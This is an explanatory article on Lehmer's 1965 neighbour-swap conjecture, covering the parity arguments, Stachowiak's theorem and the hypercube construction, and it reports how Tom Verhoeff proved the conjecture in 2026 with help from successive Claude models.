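# How Tom Verhoeff worked with AI to prove Lehmer's 1965 neighbour-swap conjecture

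## Lehmer's 1965 question and what was known before 2026

Lehmer's neighbour-swap conjecture is a problem in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and ordering finite collections. Take a row of coloured objects, several of which may share a colour. In 1965 the American mathematician D. H. Lehmer asked whether swapping two neighbours at a time can always take such a row through every possible order of its colours, showing each order once apart from small detours. Mathematicians settled many cases over the next six decades, but the general question stayed open until 2026. That year Tom Verhoeff, a retired mathematician and computer scientist of Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e) in the Netherlands, proved with the help of AI models that the answer is yes.

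Verhoeff came to the problem through the choreography of a line dance. In a small example, four dancers stand side by side, two in white and two in black. The audience sees only the costumes, so nothing changes when the two dancers in white trade places. On each beat, a dancer in white and a dancer in black who stand next to each other trade places. The choreographer wants the row to show every colour pattern exactly once. This is impossible with these four dancers. Lehmer asked how close the choreographer can always come.

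Programmers also have a practical interest in this, because a program that must go through every order of a collection does less work if each order differs little from the last. In *Generation of Permutations of Multisets*, a master's thesis at the University of Victoria in Canada, Ko (1986) described swapping two adjacent elements as an especially desirable small step, but warned that a complete list built from such swaps may not exist when some elements are repeated.

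### Arrangements and the graph that joins them

Each digit stands for a colour. An *arrangement* is one ordering of the objects in a row, such as 0011 for two objects of colour 0 followed by two of colour 1. The *colour counts* are the numbers of objects of each colour, so 0011 has colour counts (2,2) and 001122 has (2,2,2). For n objects with counts k₀, k₁ and so on, the number of arrangements is n!/(k₀! k₁! ⋯), which is 6 for (2,2) and 90 for (2,2,2). Swapping the digits assigned to the colours doesn't affect anything below, so (2,2,1) and (2,1,2) are the same problem.

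A *neighbour swap* exchanges two adjacent objects of different colours. The *neighbour-swap graph* is a network with one point for every arrangement of the objects and a line between two arrangements whenever one neighbour swap turns the first into the second. A *Hamiltonian path* follows the lines and visits every point exactly once, and a *Hamiltonian cycle* also returns to its start. Three objects of three different colours have six arrangements, and their graph is a single Hamiltonian cycle: 012, 021, 201, 210, 120, 102, and back to 012.

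The first difficulty arises with four objects, at colour counts (2,2). It helps to count *inversions*, the pairs of positions in which the larger digit is to the left of the smaller one.

| Arrangement | Inversions | Neighbours in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 0011 | 0 | 0101 |
| 0101 | 1 | 0011, 0110, 1001 |
| 0110 | 2 | 0101, 1010 |
| 1001 | 2 | 0101, 1010 |
| 1010 | 3 | 0110, 1001, 1100 |
| 1100 | 4 | 1010 |

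A neighbour swap reverses the order of one pair of objects and leaves every other pair alone, so it changes the number of inversions by exactly one. Any path through the graph therefore alternates between arrangements with an even number of inversions and arrangements with an odd number. A Hamiltonian path would visit all six arrangements once each, so the numbers of even and odd arrangements would have to be equal or differ by one. Four arrangements are even (0011, 0110, 1001, 1100) and only two are odd (0101, 1010), so no Hamiltonian path exists.

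Lehmer's remedy was to allow *spurs*. A spur is a detour that steps from one arrangement, its base, to a neighbouring one, its tip, and straight back. The route visits the base twice and the tip once. In the (2,2) graph, the arrangements 0101, 0110, 1010 and 1001 form a square, while 0011 is joined only to 0101 and 1100 only to 1010. A route can therefore go round the square with two spurs, in the order 0101, 0011, 0101, 0110, 1010, 1100, 1010, 1001, 0101. Counting the start and finish as one visit, it visits the two bases twice and every other arrangement once.

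Lehmer called such a route an imperfect Hamiltonian path and conjectured that every neighbour-swap graph has one. He did not specify which arrangements should be the tips or how few tips there should be, as Verhoeff (2026) notes in *A proof of Lehmer's permutation conjecture for neighbor-swap graphs*. The conjecture requires only that such a route exist, with no base carrying more than one spur.

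### Counting the surplus

Imbalances like the one at (2,2) also occur in larger cases, and there is an exact formula for them. Each row can be divided into *dominoes*, which are positions 1 and 2, positions 3 and 4, and so on, with the last position left over if the length is odd. A domino is *mixed* if its two colours differ and a *double* if they are equal. A *stutter* is an arrangement in which every domino is a double, such as 001122 or 00112, where the final 2 is left over. The stutters of (2,2) are 0011 and 1100, the two arrangements attached to the square.

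The number of even arrangements minus the number of odd arrangements equals the number of stutters. To prove this, take any arrangement that is not a stutter and swap the two objects in its first mixed domino. The result is also a non-stutter, and its first mixed domino is in the same position because every domino before it is still a double. Applying the rule again therefore restores the original arrangement, so the rule sorts the non-stutters into pairs. The two members of a pair are one neighbour swap apart, so one is even and the other odd. In the (2,2) graph, the pairs are 0101 with 1001, and 0110 with 1010. All non-stutters cancel, and only the stutters remain to be counted.

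Every stutter has an even number of inversions. The two equal objects in a double form no inversion. Between two doubles of different colours there are four pairs of objects, and either all four are inversions or none are. A double and the single object at the end contribute 2 inversions or 0. The total is therefore even, and the formula follows. Verhoeff credits the pairing to Frank Ruskey, who published it in 1992.

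If two or more colours have an odd count, there are no stutters, because a stutter has room for only one unpaired object. Otherwise, there are as many stutters as arrangements with half the colour counts, rounded down, because each stutter becomes one of these when each pair is replaced by one object and any single object at the end is dropped. Hence (2,2,1), with 30 arrangements, has two stutters, 00112 and 11002, and its arrangements split into 16 even and 14 odd. There are 6 stutters among the 90 arrangements for (2,2,2), and 90 among the 34,650 for (4,4,4).

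This also gives a lower bound on the number of spurs in a tour. Removing the spurs from a closed walk leaves a cycle, which has as many even arrangements as odd ones, so the surplus of even arrangements must come from the spur tips. A closed walk therefore needs at least as many spurs as there are stutters. An open walk can have at most one fewer. For example, the walk 0011, 0101, 0110, 1010, 1100, 1010, 1001 covers (2,2) with a single spur.

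### Verhoeff's reformulation of 2017

Lehmer's conjecture leaves the choice of tips open, which makes it hard to approach. In 2017 Verhoeff proposed always using the stutters as the tips. This leaves the simpler problem of deleting the stutters from the graph and finding an ordinary Hamiltonian path or cycle, without detours, through the remaining vertices.

This is enough for two reasons. First, a stutter with at least two colours always has a non-stutter next to it. Somewhere in the row, two consecutive dominoes have different colours, or the last domino differs in colour from the single object behind it. A swap across that boundary breaks up a double, as when 0011 becomes 0101, so each stutter is one step from the route.

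The other fact is that no non-stutter is next to two stutters. Any two different stutters have at least one pair of doubles in opposite orders. Moving from one stutter to the other must reverse all four pairs of objects between those two doubles, and each swap reverses only one pair, so the stutters are at least four swaps apart. If they had a common neighbour, they would be only two swaps apart. Given a Hamiltonian path or cycle through the non-stutters, one can choose a non-stutter next to each stutter. When the route reaches that non-stutter, it steps out to the stutter and back. No arrangement is the base of two spurs, so the result is the kind of walk Lehmer asked for.

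The parity count that ruled out a perfect tour no longer does so once the stutters are removed, because the remaining arrangements are half even and half odd. This balance is necessary for a cycle but does not guarantee one.

Verhoeff therefore proposed a stronger conjecture than Lehmer's, that the non-stutters have a Hamiltonian cycle for all colour counts with at least two colours, except in two families. The first family consists of two colours with at least one odd count. The second consists of the colour counts (2k,1,1), where one colour occurs an even number of times and two others occur once each. Both families have a Hamiltonian path through the non-stutters but no Hamiltonian cycle, and a path is enough for Lehmer's conjecture.

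For two colours, the reason is that one arrangement is a dead end. If the number of 0s is odd, the arrangement with all the 0s before all the 1s is not a stutter, because the last 0 and the first 1 share a domino. It has only one neighbour, because those two are the only pair that can trade places. A cycle has to enter and leave every point by different lines, so it cannot pass through this arrangement. If only the number of 1s is odd, the same argument applies to the arrangement with the 1s first.

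The family (2k,1,1) takes more work. It has two odd counts and therefore no stutters, so the question is about the whole graph. The arrangements split into two sides, those with 1 to the left of 2 and those with 2 to the left of 1. Crossing between the sides requires swapping an adjacent 1 and 2. The pair can have from 0 to 2k zeros before it, so there are exactly 2k+1 crossings. Parity rules out a cycle through the whole graph, though the odd number of crossings alone does not, since a cycle could leave one unused. On the side where 1 comes first, every arrangement at a crossing contains the adjacent pair 12. Each zero after the pair makes two inversions, so all these arrangements are even. Replacing the 2 with a second 1 turns this side into the graph of (2k,2), with the same inversion counts. That graph has k+1 stutters, so the side has k+1 more even arrangements than odd ones.

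A Hamiltonian cycle would cut the side into separate stretches, each entering and leaving the side at a crossing. Each stretch begins and ends on an even arrangement, so it contains one more even arrangement than odd. The side has k+1 more even arrangements than odd, so the cycle needs k+1 stretches and therefore 2k+2 crossings, but the graph has only 2k+1. At (2,1,1), for example, a cycle would need four crossings, and the graph has three (0012 to 0021, 0120 to 0210, 1200 to 2100).

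The argument does not rule out a path, because a path's two ends need not lie at crossings. For (2,1,1), this path visits all twelve arrangements: 1002, 0102, 0012, 0021, 0201, 2001, 2010, 2100, 1200, 1020, 0120, 0210. It uses all three crossings, and its ends are not neighbours.

### From bell ringers to Stachowiak's theorem

The case in which all objects differ is by far the oldest. Change ringers, who ring church bells in a constantly changing order, apparently knew in the seventeenth century how to go through every order by swapping neighbours. For three or more different objects, the sequence can form a cycle.

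Edsger Dijkstra gave one of the clearest explanations of how to list all orderings by neighbour swaps. In the summer of 1975 the American computer scientist David Gries visited him in Nuenen, near Eindhoven, and challenged him to write a program for the problem. *On a gauntlet thrown by David Gries* (Dijkstra, 1975) describes each ordering of the numbers 0 to n−1 by a code that records, for every number i, how many smaller numbers stand to its right. The entry for i can be anything from 0 to i, whatever the other entries are, and a neighbour swap changes exactly one entry by one. The program therefore has to list all codes by changing one entry by one at each step, which it can do by sweeping back and forth. The last entry rises to its maximum, the entry before it changes by one, the last entry falls to zero, and so on. Dijkstra published the note in *Acta Informatica* in 1976.

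This method fails when colours repeat, as the (2,2) graph shows. Suppose we record, for each of the two 1s, how many 0s stand to its right. The left-hand 1 always has at least as many as the right-hand one, so the two entries are no longer independent. The codes therefore fill a staircase of six cells, from (0,0) for 0011 to (2,2) for 1100, instead of a full rectangle. The easy sweep of a rectangle breaks down on this staircase, which has two corner cells with only one neighbour each.

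Lehmer's 1965 paper "Permutations by adjacent interchanges", in the *American Mathematical Monthly*, dealt with this harder setting. It also gave an algorithm, but the algorithm fails for rows of more than seven objects. Max Opperman found this almost sixty years later while programming the algorithm for a master's project at TU/e, and reports it in *Permutation generation by neighbor-swaps*, the project's online code archive.

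The first firm results concerned two colours. Peter Eades, Michael Hickey and Ronald Read proved in 1984 that a Hamiltonian path exists when both counts are odd. By 1986, when Ko wrote, three works had independently shown that no such path exists when either count is even, except in the trivial case where one colour has a single object and the graph is a line. Ko, whose supervisor was Ruskey, extended the impossibility result to any number of colours, proving that no Hamiltonian path exists if at least two colours occur more than once and at most one colour occurs an odd number of times. Ko's proof used a recurrence for the difference between the numbers of even and odd arrangements. In terms of stutters, the proof takes one line, because the rows that meet Ko's conditions are those with two or more stutters.

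That left open whether a path exists in all the rows where parity does not forbid it. Grzegorz Stachowiak answered this in 1992 using partially ordered sets. If the objects of each colour are numbered from left to right and must keep that order, each arrangement of the row is a way of merging several fixed queues into one. Stachowiak studied the graphs that these merged orders form and proved that a Hamiltonian path exists whenever at least two counts are odd. With three or more colours there is even a Hamiltonian cycle, except at (2k,1,1), where Stachowiak proved that none exists. Verhoeff's 2026 proof uses this theorem without reproving it.

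Stachowiak's result settled the question for every row without stutters. It left open the rows with stutters, for which Lehmer had introduced spurs. There was no obvious way to extend the method to them, because the non-stutters of a row are in general not the set of all merged orders of anything. Donald Knuth included Lehmer's question in *The Art of Computer Programming*, the standard multi-volume work on algorithms, as Exercise 53 of section 7.2.1.3. He rated it M46 on a scale that runs up to 50. The M stands for mathematical content, and the 46 marks it as an unsolved research problem.

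### Work at Eindhoven, 2013 to 2024

Verhoeff studied and took his doctorate at TU/e, then stayed there as an assistant professor. His field was software engineering rather than combinatorics. According to TU/e's profile page, *Tom Verhoeff*, he also served on the board of the Dutch Mathematics Olympiad and chaired a foundation for mathematical art. His own home page, *Dr. ir. Tom Verhoeff*, says he directed the 1999 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest in Eindhoven and chaired the scientific committee of the International Olympiad in Informatics from 1999 to 2007.

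Besides the reformulation, Verhoeff's 2017 article contained two theorems. One is that, for rows of two colours, the non-stutters always have a Hamiltonian path, and they have a Hamiltonian cycle exactly when both counts are even. This proved Lehmer's conjecture for two colours.

The other theorem was a partial result for three or more colours with at most one odd count. In that case, the non-stutters can be divided into separate cycles that together visit each of them once. With counts (2,2,2), for example, one can sort the 84 non-stutters by their last two objects. If these are equal, say 22, the four objects in front of them form a non-stutter of (2,2), and the square from the earlier example provides a cycle of length four. There are three such squares, one for each colour. If the last two objects differ, say 1 and 2 in either order, the four objects in front have colour counts (2,1,1).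 Those twelve arrangements have a Hamiltonian path, such as the one above with its digits renamed. Following it with 12 at the end of the row, swapping the last two objects, following it backwards with 21 at the end, and swapping again gives a cycle of length 24. There are three of these cycles as well, and together with the squares they cover all 84 non-stutters.

But that is six cycles, and the conjecture requires one. Two cycles can be merged if they run side by side for a step and two lines of the graph connect them there, so that the route can cross from one to the other. Verhoeff's six cycles for (2,2,2) had 16 such places. He also found many in experiments with other rows, and he thought the approach promising. But he lacked an argument that suitable places exist for all colour counts and connect all the cycles to each other.

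More was known about one family in this range, with colour counts (2j,2,1). E. J. van Duijnhoven described a Hamiltonian cycle for it in a 2013 bachelor's project at TU/e, and Verhoeff sketched a simpler one in 2017 but left the final merging step implicit. *Constructing shortest covering walks of neighbour-swap graphs* (2019) is a later bachelor's thesis from Eindhoven that Verhoeff supervised.

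The most ambitious of these projects was Opperman's master's thesis of December 2024, *Proving Lehmer's conjecture*, which set out to merge the separate cycles in every case. In the notes to the code, Opperman states that the work proves both Verhoeff's conjecture and Lehmer's. Verhoeff disagrees. According to his preprint, the proof is incomplete because the thesis does not establish that all the lines needed for the merging steps are present. In the example he details, Opperman treats a line the argument requires as the same line that another section guarantees, but the two are different. Without their last two objects, the arrangements on the required line end in a colour with an even count, while those on the guaranteed line end in a colour with an odd count.

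Opperman also warns in the notes that the program meant to produce the Hamiltonian cycle stops with an error at (2,2,1,1,1) and (3,3,3,2), because it uses incorrect lines between the cycles there. Both cases have three odd counts, so Stachowiak's theorem guarantees that each has a Hamiltonian cycle. The errors therefore count against the merging method but are not evidence against the conjecture. In 2026, Verhoeff used none of the thesis's results and said that, to his knowledge, the theorem was still open in the refereed literature.

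At the beginning of 2026, the reformulated conjecture remained unproved for cases with three or more colours and at most one odd count. The smallest such case, (2,2,1), has 28 non-stutters, and a patient person can find a cycle through them by hand. The difficulty was proving that a cycle exists for all of the infinitely many such colour counts. Beyond the family (2j,2,1), the only general result was that their non-stutters fall into separate cycles.

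## The participants' account: March to September 2026

Almost the whole story of how the proof came about comes from Verhoeff. His preprint has a short section on the proof's origins and a page of acknowledgements. *How a mathematician watched AI grow from servant to grandmaster* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+ that draws on a TU/e press release, also quotes him several times. These are all recollections, and some details conflict, but the outline is the same in each. From the spring of 2026, Verhoeff worked with one AI model after another on a very long proof. In late September, a newly released model found a much shorter one using a different approach.

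### A challenge in March

Verhoeff was sceptical of AI at first. He writes that around 2024 it still seemed like a child at research-level mathematics. IO+ quotes him as saying that in December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was "still making very basic mistakes". He does not say whether the problems he had given it included Lehmer's conjecture.

In March 2026 Anton Bakker dared Verhoeff to pick the problem up again. "Software is done, and I bet mathematics as well," Bakker said, and Verhoeff replied that he did not believe it one bit. The preprint thanks Bakker without identifying him. He is probably the Dutch-born sculptor of that name who makes mathematical art, a field in which Verhoeff is also active.

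Also in March, Verhoeff asked a model to solve the problem outright. He mentions this only in passing, saying that he got nothing useful out of it. He doesn't name the model or say how many times he tried.

In the acknowledgements, Verhoeff places Bakker's challenge in "last March, when Opus 4.7 appeared". But Opus 4.7, a Claude model made by the American company Anthropic, came out on 16 April, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). The newest Opus model in March was Opus 4.6, which Anthropic (2026) had described in a technical report in February. Verhoeff's remarks in IO+ fit the release date better, since he says there that things had changed by May, when Opus 4.7 showed "a mature understanding" and could serve as an advanced assistant.

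Anthropic lets some testers try its models early, but Verhoeff does not claim to have been one. The simplest reading is that the challenge and the failed attempt both happened in March, the attempt used an older model, and the productive conversations began after mid-April. If so, the March failure is not evidence about Opus 4.7.

### Six months on the long route

Besides Opus 4.7, Verhoeff used Opus 4.8, Fable 5, its update Fable 5.1, and Opus 5. Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May (Axios, *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8*, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, is dated 24 July and already describes Fable 5 as the company's most capable generally available model. Fable 5.1 followed a few weeks before the account ends (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, 2026). The project therefore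 got a new model every month or two.

Verhoeff was pleasantly surprised by how mature the first discussions were, but he describes the progress after that as slow. He worked closely with the models, using them as assistants. Anthropic had promoted Opus 4.7 mainly for programming and did not mention mathematics in its announcement. Some of the advertised strengths also suit a long mathematical project, however. Anthropic said the model could handle long and complex tasks, check its own output before reporting back, and keep notes from one session to the next.

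Verhoeff has not published the long proof and sketches its method in a few lines. The project began with an attempt to merge separate cycles that together visit every non-stutter once, the approach his 2017 article had left unfinished. Later, the arrangements were split by the colours at the end of the row, and the lines where cycles would be joined were fixed before the cycles were built.

A small case shows why one might want to fix the lines first. The 84 non-stutters of (2,2,2) fall into three blocks of 28, according to the colour of the last object. Within a block the last object never changes, and ignoring it leaves a copy of the non-stutters of (2,2,1), which have a Hamiltonian cycle. The task is then to merge the three blocks' cycles into one.

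The arrangements 220101 and 202101 are neighbours, and both end in 1. Swapping the last two objects in each gives 220110 and 202110, which are also neighbours and end in 0. If the cycle in the first block steps directly from 220101 to 202101, and the cycle in the second steps directly from 220110 to 202110, one can merge the cycles by replacing those two steps with the swaps of the last two objects.

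This works only if both cycles contain the required steps, and an arbitrary cycle may not. The 28 non-stutters of (2,2,1) have 44 lines between them, and a Hamiltonian cycle uses only 28. Some lines lie on no Hamiltonian cycle. For example, the arrangement 02011 has three neighbours: 00211, 20011 and 02101. The first two have only two neighbours each, so a Hamiltonian cycle has to use both of their lines, including the ones to 02011. Because a cycle uses only two lines at each arrangement, it can never include the line from 02011 to 02101. Any plan for (2,2,2) that relies on stepping from 020112 to 021012 will therefore fail, whichever cycle one picks.

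Choosing the lines first avoids such surprises, but it makes the theorem harder because each set of colour counts must then have a Hamiltonian cycle that runs along the chosen lines, not just any Hamiltonian cycle. Because the blocks are copies of shorter rows, the requirement also applies to those rows. For example, the longer row's cycle can step from 220101 to 202101 only if the shorter row's cycle steps from 22010 to 20210. Odd and even counts also behave differently, and the family (2k,1,1) has no Hamiltonian cycle to build on.

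That is presumably how the project ended up with what Verhoeff calls a large case analysis. It also needed several large finite certificates. A finite certificate is an explicit object, such as a cycle written out in full, that settles a single case the general argument does not cover. Anyone can check a certificate step by step, but it gives little idea of why the theorem is true.

The proof was finished after about six months. Verhoeff put its length at almost 200 pages of dense mathematics, and IO+ put it at around 150. A version in Lean, a computer language in which a program checks every step of a proof, ran to more than 100,000 lines. On this account, Verhoeff had a computer-checked proof of Lehmer's conjecture before the short proof existed, but not yet one that another mathematician could reasonably be expected to read.

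### The September brief

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), and Verhoeff's preprint is dated 30 September. Unless he had early access, the work described below took at most eight days.

According to Verhoeff, the new model's task was deliberately different from earlier ones. It was to find a short and elegant proof, study the failure patterns, and survey untried ways of representing the problem. In his acknowledgements, Verhoeff writes that Bakker asked Opus 5.5 for a simple proof from scratch, but IO+ reports that Verhoeff did. The discrepancy matters mostly for the question of credit.

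Opus 5.5 proposed reading each row as a sequence of dominoes and grouping the arrangements that differ only in the order within each domino. On small rows in which every colour occurs an even number of times, joining cycles from these groups gave a Hamiltonian cycle through all the non-stutters. The model then developed this idea into two theorems, one for rows with only even counts and one for rows with a single odd count. Together they cover every case that Stachowiak's theorem left open.

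Accounts differ on how long the proof took. In the acknowledgements, Verhoeff writes that Opus 5.5 came up with a simple proof within a couple of hours. IO+ makes the smaller claim that the model produced the two core ideas within a few hours. The preprint's section on the proof's origins agrees better with IO+, since it describes the idea emerging from a first phase of study and the theorems taking shape over several further rounds of work. The hours therefore probably refer to the ideas and perhaps a first draft, and finishing the article probably took days more.

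The later rounds used several AI agents, meaning runs of a model that each carry out a task with some independence and pass on the result. The work consisted of writing the proof, recomputing every construction independently, trying to break the argument, and refereeing it by hand. Separating these tasks makes sense because a run that has just written a faulty step may well accept it on rereading. A separate run instructed to recompute the result or look for errors is more likely to catch the mistake. Verhoeff does not say how many agents or rounds there were, or whether people or agents did the refereeing.

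The published text derives the proof again in its own notation. Two other AI systems did most of the programming and the new Lean version. The proof was fewer than 30 pages long.

Opus 5.5 may not have started entirely fresh. IO+ reports that Verhoeff did not give the model the long proof, and he writes that the new proof uses nothing from the old route. But a model can hardly study failure patterns or look for untried representations without information about what had failed and what people had tried. Opus 5.5 may have received a summary of the earlier work or found the earlier attempts in the literature. The failures could also have been its own false starts in September. Even without any of the long proof, a summary would have been a real advantage over the March attempt, because it would have shown that half a year of splitting by last colours had led to an unreadable case analysis, which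 is a good reason to look elsewhere.

### The case as evidence of AI progress

Verhoeff sees the episode as a sign that the mathematical abilities of AI models are "advancing at a remarkable pace". He had seen GPT-5.2 make elementary mistakes in December, Opus 4.7 act as a capable assistant by May, and Opus 5.5 solve the problem on its own in September.

Test scores also support the general trend. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs a mathematics test called FrontierMath, and Tier 4 is its hardest set of problems. Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent on Tier 4 in early 2026, and Fable 5 later reached 88 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In between, Opus 4.7, the Anthropic model of 16 April, scored 32 per cent, and Opus 4.8 scored 56 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* page.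 Verhoeff's timing also matches what other mathematicians saw. According to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?*, an account of the summer's events, it became clear in the middle of May that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics.

Anthropic says little about Opus 5.5's mathematical ability. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model lists "mathematical and scientific reasoning" among the gains over Opus 5. The launch announcement calls the model a major step up, but illustrates this with software, including a tester's migration of 680,000 lines of code in less than a day. The product page, *Claude Opus 5.5*, doesn't list mathematics among the model's uses, but it does mention coordinating other agents and learning from one session to the next, which both match Verhoeff's account of the later rounds. LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results, ranks Opus 5.5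 third on FrontierMath Tier 4, based on Epoch AI's own run.

Anthropic puts Opus 5.5 at the level of Fable 5.1 "on most work", which complicates the comparison with earlier models. Verhoeff had used Fable 5 and then Fable 5.1 before Opus 5.5 came out. If Fable 5.1 was about as good at mathematics as Opus 5.5, Verhoeff may already have been using a model capable of finding the short proof while working on the long one. Fable 5 had also scored far higher than Opus 4.7 on Epoch AI's test, yet Verhoeff describes no sudden breakthrough when he switched to Fable 5.

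There are two possible explanations for this. Opus 5.5 may be better than the Fable models at finding a new way to look at a problem, an ability that might not show up in Anthropic's summary or a benchmark score. Or the Fable models may have had this ability but no occasion to use it, because their job was to push the long route forward. The main lesson Verhoeff draws for research method fits the second explanation at least as well as the first, because his contrast between one idea about a representation and months of case analysis is about how the work was done.

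The March attempt seems a better comparison, since the aim both times was for a model to solve the problem by itself, but more than the model had changed by September. The September brief included an instruction to look for untried representations, and Verhoeff does not report giving one in March. The agents were another difference. The American Bazaar reported that Anthropic introduced a feature for coordinating many agents in its programming tool in late May, together with Opus 4.8. Verhoeff does not say whether he used this feature, but it was not available to him in March.

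Verhoeff and Bakker also knew far more by September. They had a proof of the conjecture, so they did not need to worry about counterexamples or wonder whether the reformulation with stutters was too strong. They also had half a year's practice in questioning models and judging the answers. The programs and Lean files from the long route may have helped them test new ideas faster, although the earlier programs are not part of the published package.

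All of this makes the case a weaker measure of how much the models improved between March and September, but it takes much less away from what Opus 5.5 did. A good brief can prompt a model to look for a new representation without supplying one. Verhoeff had published the reformulated conjecture nine years earlier, and several Eindhoven students had worked on the problem since. Dominoes were already part of the theory, because they define the stutters, but nobody had used them to divide up all the arrangements in this way and built a complete proof on that division.

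Finding out what made the difference would require changing one thing at a time. It would be particularly useful to give Fable 5.1 the September brief and Opus 5.5 the March request. If Fable 5.1 also found the domino grouping, the brief would account for much of the difference. If Opus 5.5 found it with the March request, and the older models still failed with the September brief, that would be good evidence that the new model was the cause.

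All the models in such a comparison would need the same papers, notes, tools, agents and computing time. Each would also need many runs. A model that finds the proof in one run out of five has an 80% chance of failing a single attempt, so one failure in March is weak evidence about the model used. The judges would have to decide in advance what counts as success, such as a complete proof of under 30 pages that also passes a check in Lean, and record every hint that a person gave.

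Epoch AI's tests already meet some of these conditions. In the comparison The Decoder describes, all the models ran on a whole set of problems with the same supporting software and at maximum reasoning effort. However, solving a test problem differs from finding a short proof when a long one already exists. A closer match would be a collection of open research problems, chosen before anyone knows which ones the models can solve. Lehmer's conjecture drew attention because the attempt succeeded, and mathematicians who get nowhere with a model have less reason to write about it.

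Lehmer's conjecture is now a poor test for new models. Any model trained after the preprint appeared may have the proof in its training data, and an older one could find it online unless the testers block its internet access. The models from Verhoeff's list can still be tested on the conjecture for as long as Anthropic keeps them available.

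## The written proof when every colour occurs an even number of times

Verhoeff's written proof splits into cases by how many colours occur an odd number of times. Stachowiak's theorem already covers two or more such colours, and the argument for exactly one builds on the case in which every colour occurs an even number of times. This all-even case is therefore the core of the proof, and it contains both ideas that Verhoeff credits to Claude Opus 5.5.

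The theorem for this case is that if a row has at least two colours and each occurs an even number of times, its non-stutters have a Hamiltonian cycle. This is enough to prove Lehmer's conjecture in this case.

### Dividing the arrangements into hypercubes

Every neighbour swap happens either inside a domino or across the border between two dominoes. A *flip* swaps the two objects inside a mixed domino. A *border swap* exchanges the last object of one domino with the first of the next.

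For example, the arrangement 01331022 has two objects of each of four colours. Its dominoes are 01, 33, 10 and 22, of which 01 and 10 are mixed. Flipping these two in every combination gives the four arrangements 01331022, 10331022, 10330122 and 01330122. Each is one flip from the next, and the last is one flip from the first, so they form a square in the neighbour-swap graph.

In the same way, an arrangement with r mixed dominoes belongs to a set of 2^r arrangements. Each mixed domino has two possible orders, recorded as 0 or 1, so the set corresponds to all strings of r bits, and a flip changes one bit. These strings, with a line between any two that differ in one bit, form the r-dimensional hypercube. This is the standard definition, given in *Combinatorial Gray codes* (Mütze, 2022), a survey of lists in which each item differs only slightly from the last. A hypercube of dimension 2 is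 a square and one of dimension 3 is an ordinary cube. A stutter has no mixed dominoes, so it is a hypercube of dimension 0, a single point.

The contents of the dominoes, ignoring the order inside each one, determine the hypercube, so we can write the square above as 01-33-01-22. A flip does not change these contents, but a border swap always does. If the dominoes are ab and cd, with b different from c, the swap produces ac and bd, and ac is a different pair of colours from ab. The hypercubes therefore do not overlap, and only border swaps lead from one to another.

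A hypercube of dimension 1 would be a serious problem, because it consists of two arrangements and one line, and two points cannot form a cycle. Such hypercubes do exist when some counts are odd. With colour counts (3,1), for instance, 0001 and 0010 form one. But they cannot exist when all counts are even. Each double of a colour contains two objects of that colour, and each mixed domino containing the colour has one. For a colour c that occurs k times, this gives

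k = 2 × (number of doubles cc) + (number of mixed dominoes containing c).

If k is even, the number of mixed dominoes containing c is even too. An arrangement can't have 01 as its only mixed domino, because colour 0 would then be in exactly one mixed domino. Every non-stutter therefore has at least two mixed dominoes and lies in a hypercube of dimension 2 or more, which has a Hamiltonian cycle.

This already divides the non-stutters into separate cycles, as Verhoeff's 2017 theorem did. There are now more cycles. The 84 non-stutters of (2,2,2) form nine squares and six cubes, compared with six cycles in 2017. But the new pieces are much better understood. Some of the 2017 cycles relied on Stachowiak's theorem, which guarantees a route through a piece but does not let one choose which lines the route follows. A hypercube allows a great deal of choice, and the rest of the proof depends on it.

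### Splicing two cycles

The proof joins two hypercubes with a *stitch*, a square of four arrangements. The stitch combines a border swap with the flip of a mixed domino that the swap does not touch, so the two moves give the same result in either order.

For example, swapping positions 2 and 3 of 10331022 gives 13031022, which lies in the cube 13-03-01-22. This swap leaves the third domino, 10, unchanged. Flipping that domino in both arrangements gives 10330122 and 13030122, which also differ by one border swap. The four arrangements form a square with one side in each hypercube and two sides connecting the hypercubes.

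If the cycle through the first hypercube contains the step from 10331022 to 10330122, and the cycle through the second contains the step from 13031022 to 13030122, then replacing these two steps with the two border swaps joins the cycles into one through all twelve arrangements. The third domino is mixed in the four arrangements at the ends of the replaced steps, so the new cycle still avoids the stutters.

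When many hypercubes are joined in this way, the stitches should form a *tree*, a network that connects all the hypercubes without any loops. Each stitch then joins two cycles that are still separate, whatever the order of the stitches. If the stitches formed a closed loop, the last one would join a cycle to itself, and the exchange of lines could break that cycle in two. Each line that a stitch removes must also be on the original cycle of its hypercube, and no two stitches may remove the same line.

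Gregor, Mütze and Nummenpalo had used this general strategy in *A short proof of the middle levels theorem* (2017). They covered the bit strings of length 2n+1 that have n or n+1 ones with separate cycles, then joined the cycles along a tree, using hexagons where Verhoeff's proof uses squares. Mütze's later version, *A book proof of the middle levels theorem* (2023), takes only two pages, partly because its hexagons never interfere with one another. For Lehmer's problem, the difficulty was finding suitable pieces and a tree that works for all colour counts.

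### The whole construction for (4,2)

A row of four 0s and two 1s has 15 arrangements. Three are stutters (000011, 001100 and 110000), and the other twelve form three squares.

| Square | Mixed dominoes | Arrangements in order round the square |
|---|---|---|
| A | second and third | 001001, 000101, 000110, 001010 |
| B | first and third | 010010, 100010, 100001, 010001 |
| C | first and second | 010100, 011000, 101000, 100100 |

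Two stitches are enough to join three squares. One joins A and B by swapping positions 2 and 3, which takes 001010 to 010010 and 001001 to 010001. This stitch removes the line between 001010 and 001001 from A, and the line between 010010 and 010001 from B. The result is a cycle of eight arrangements.

Square C joins this cycle at B through a swap of positions 4 and 5, which takes 010010 to 010100 and 100010 to 100100. This stitch removes the line between 010010 and 100010 from B, and the line between 010100 and 100100 from C. The complete cycle is

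001001, 000101, 000110, 001010, 010010, 010100, 011000, 101000, 100100, 100010, 100001, 010001, and back to 001001.

Four of its twelve steps cross between squares:

- 001010 to 010010, from A to B
- 010010 to 010100, from B to C
- 100100 to 100010, from C to B
- 010001 to 001001, from B to A

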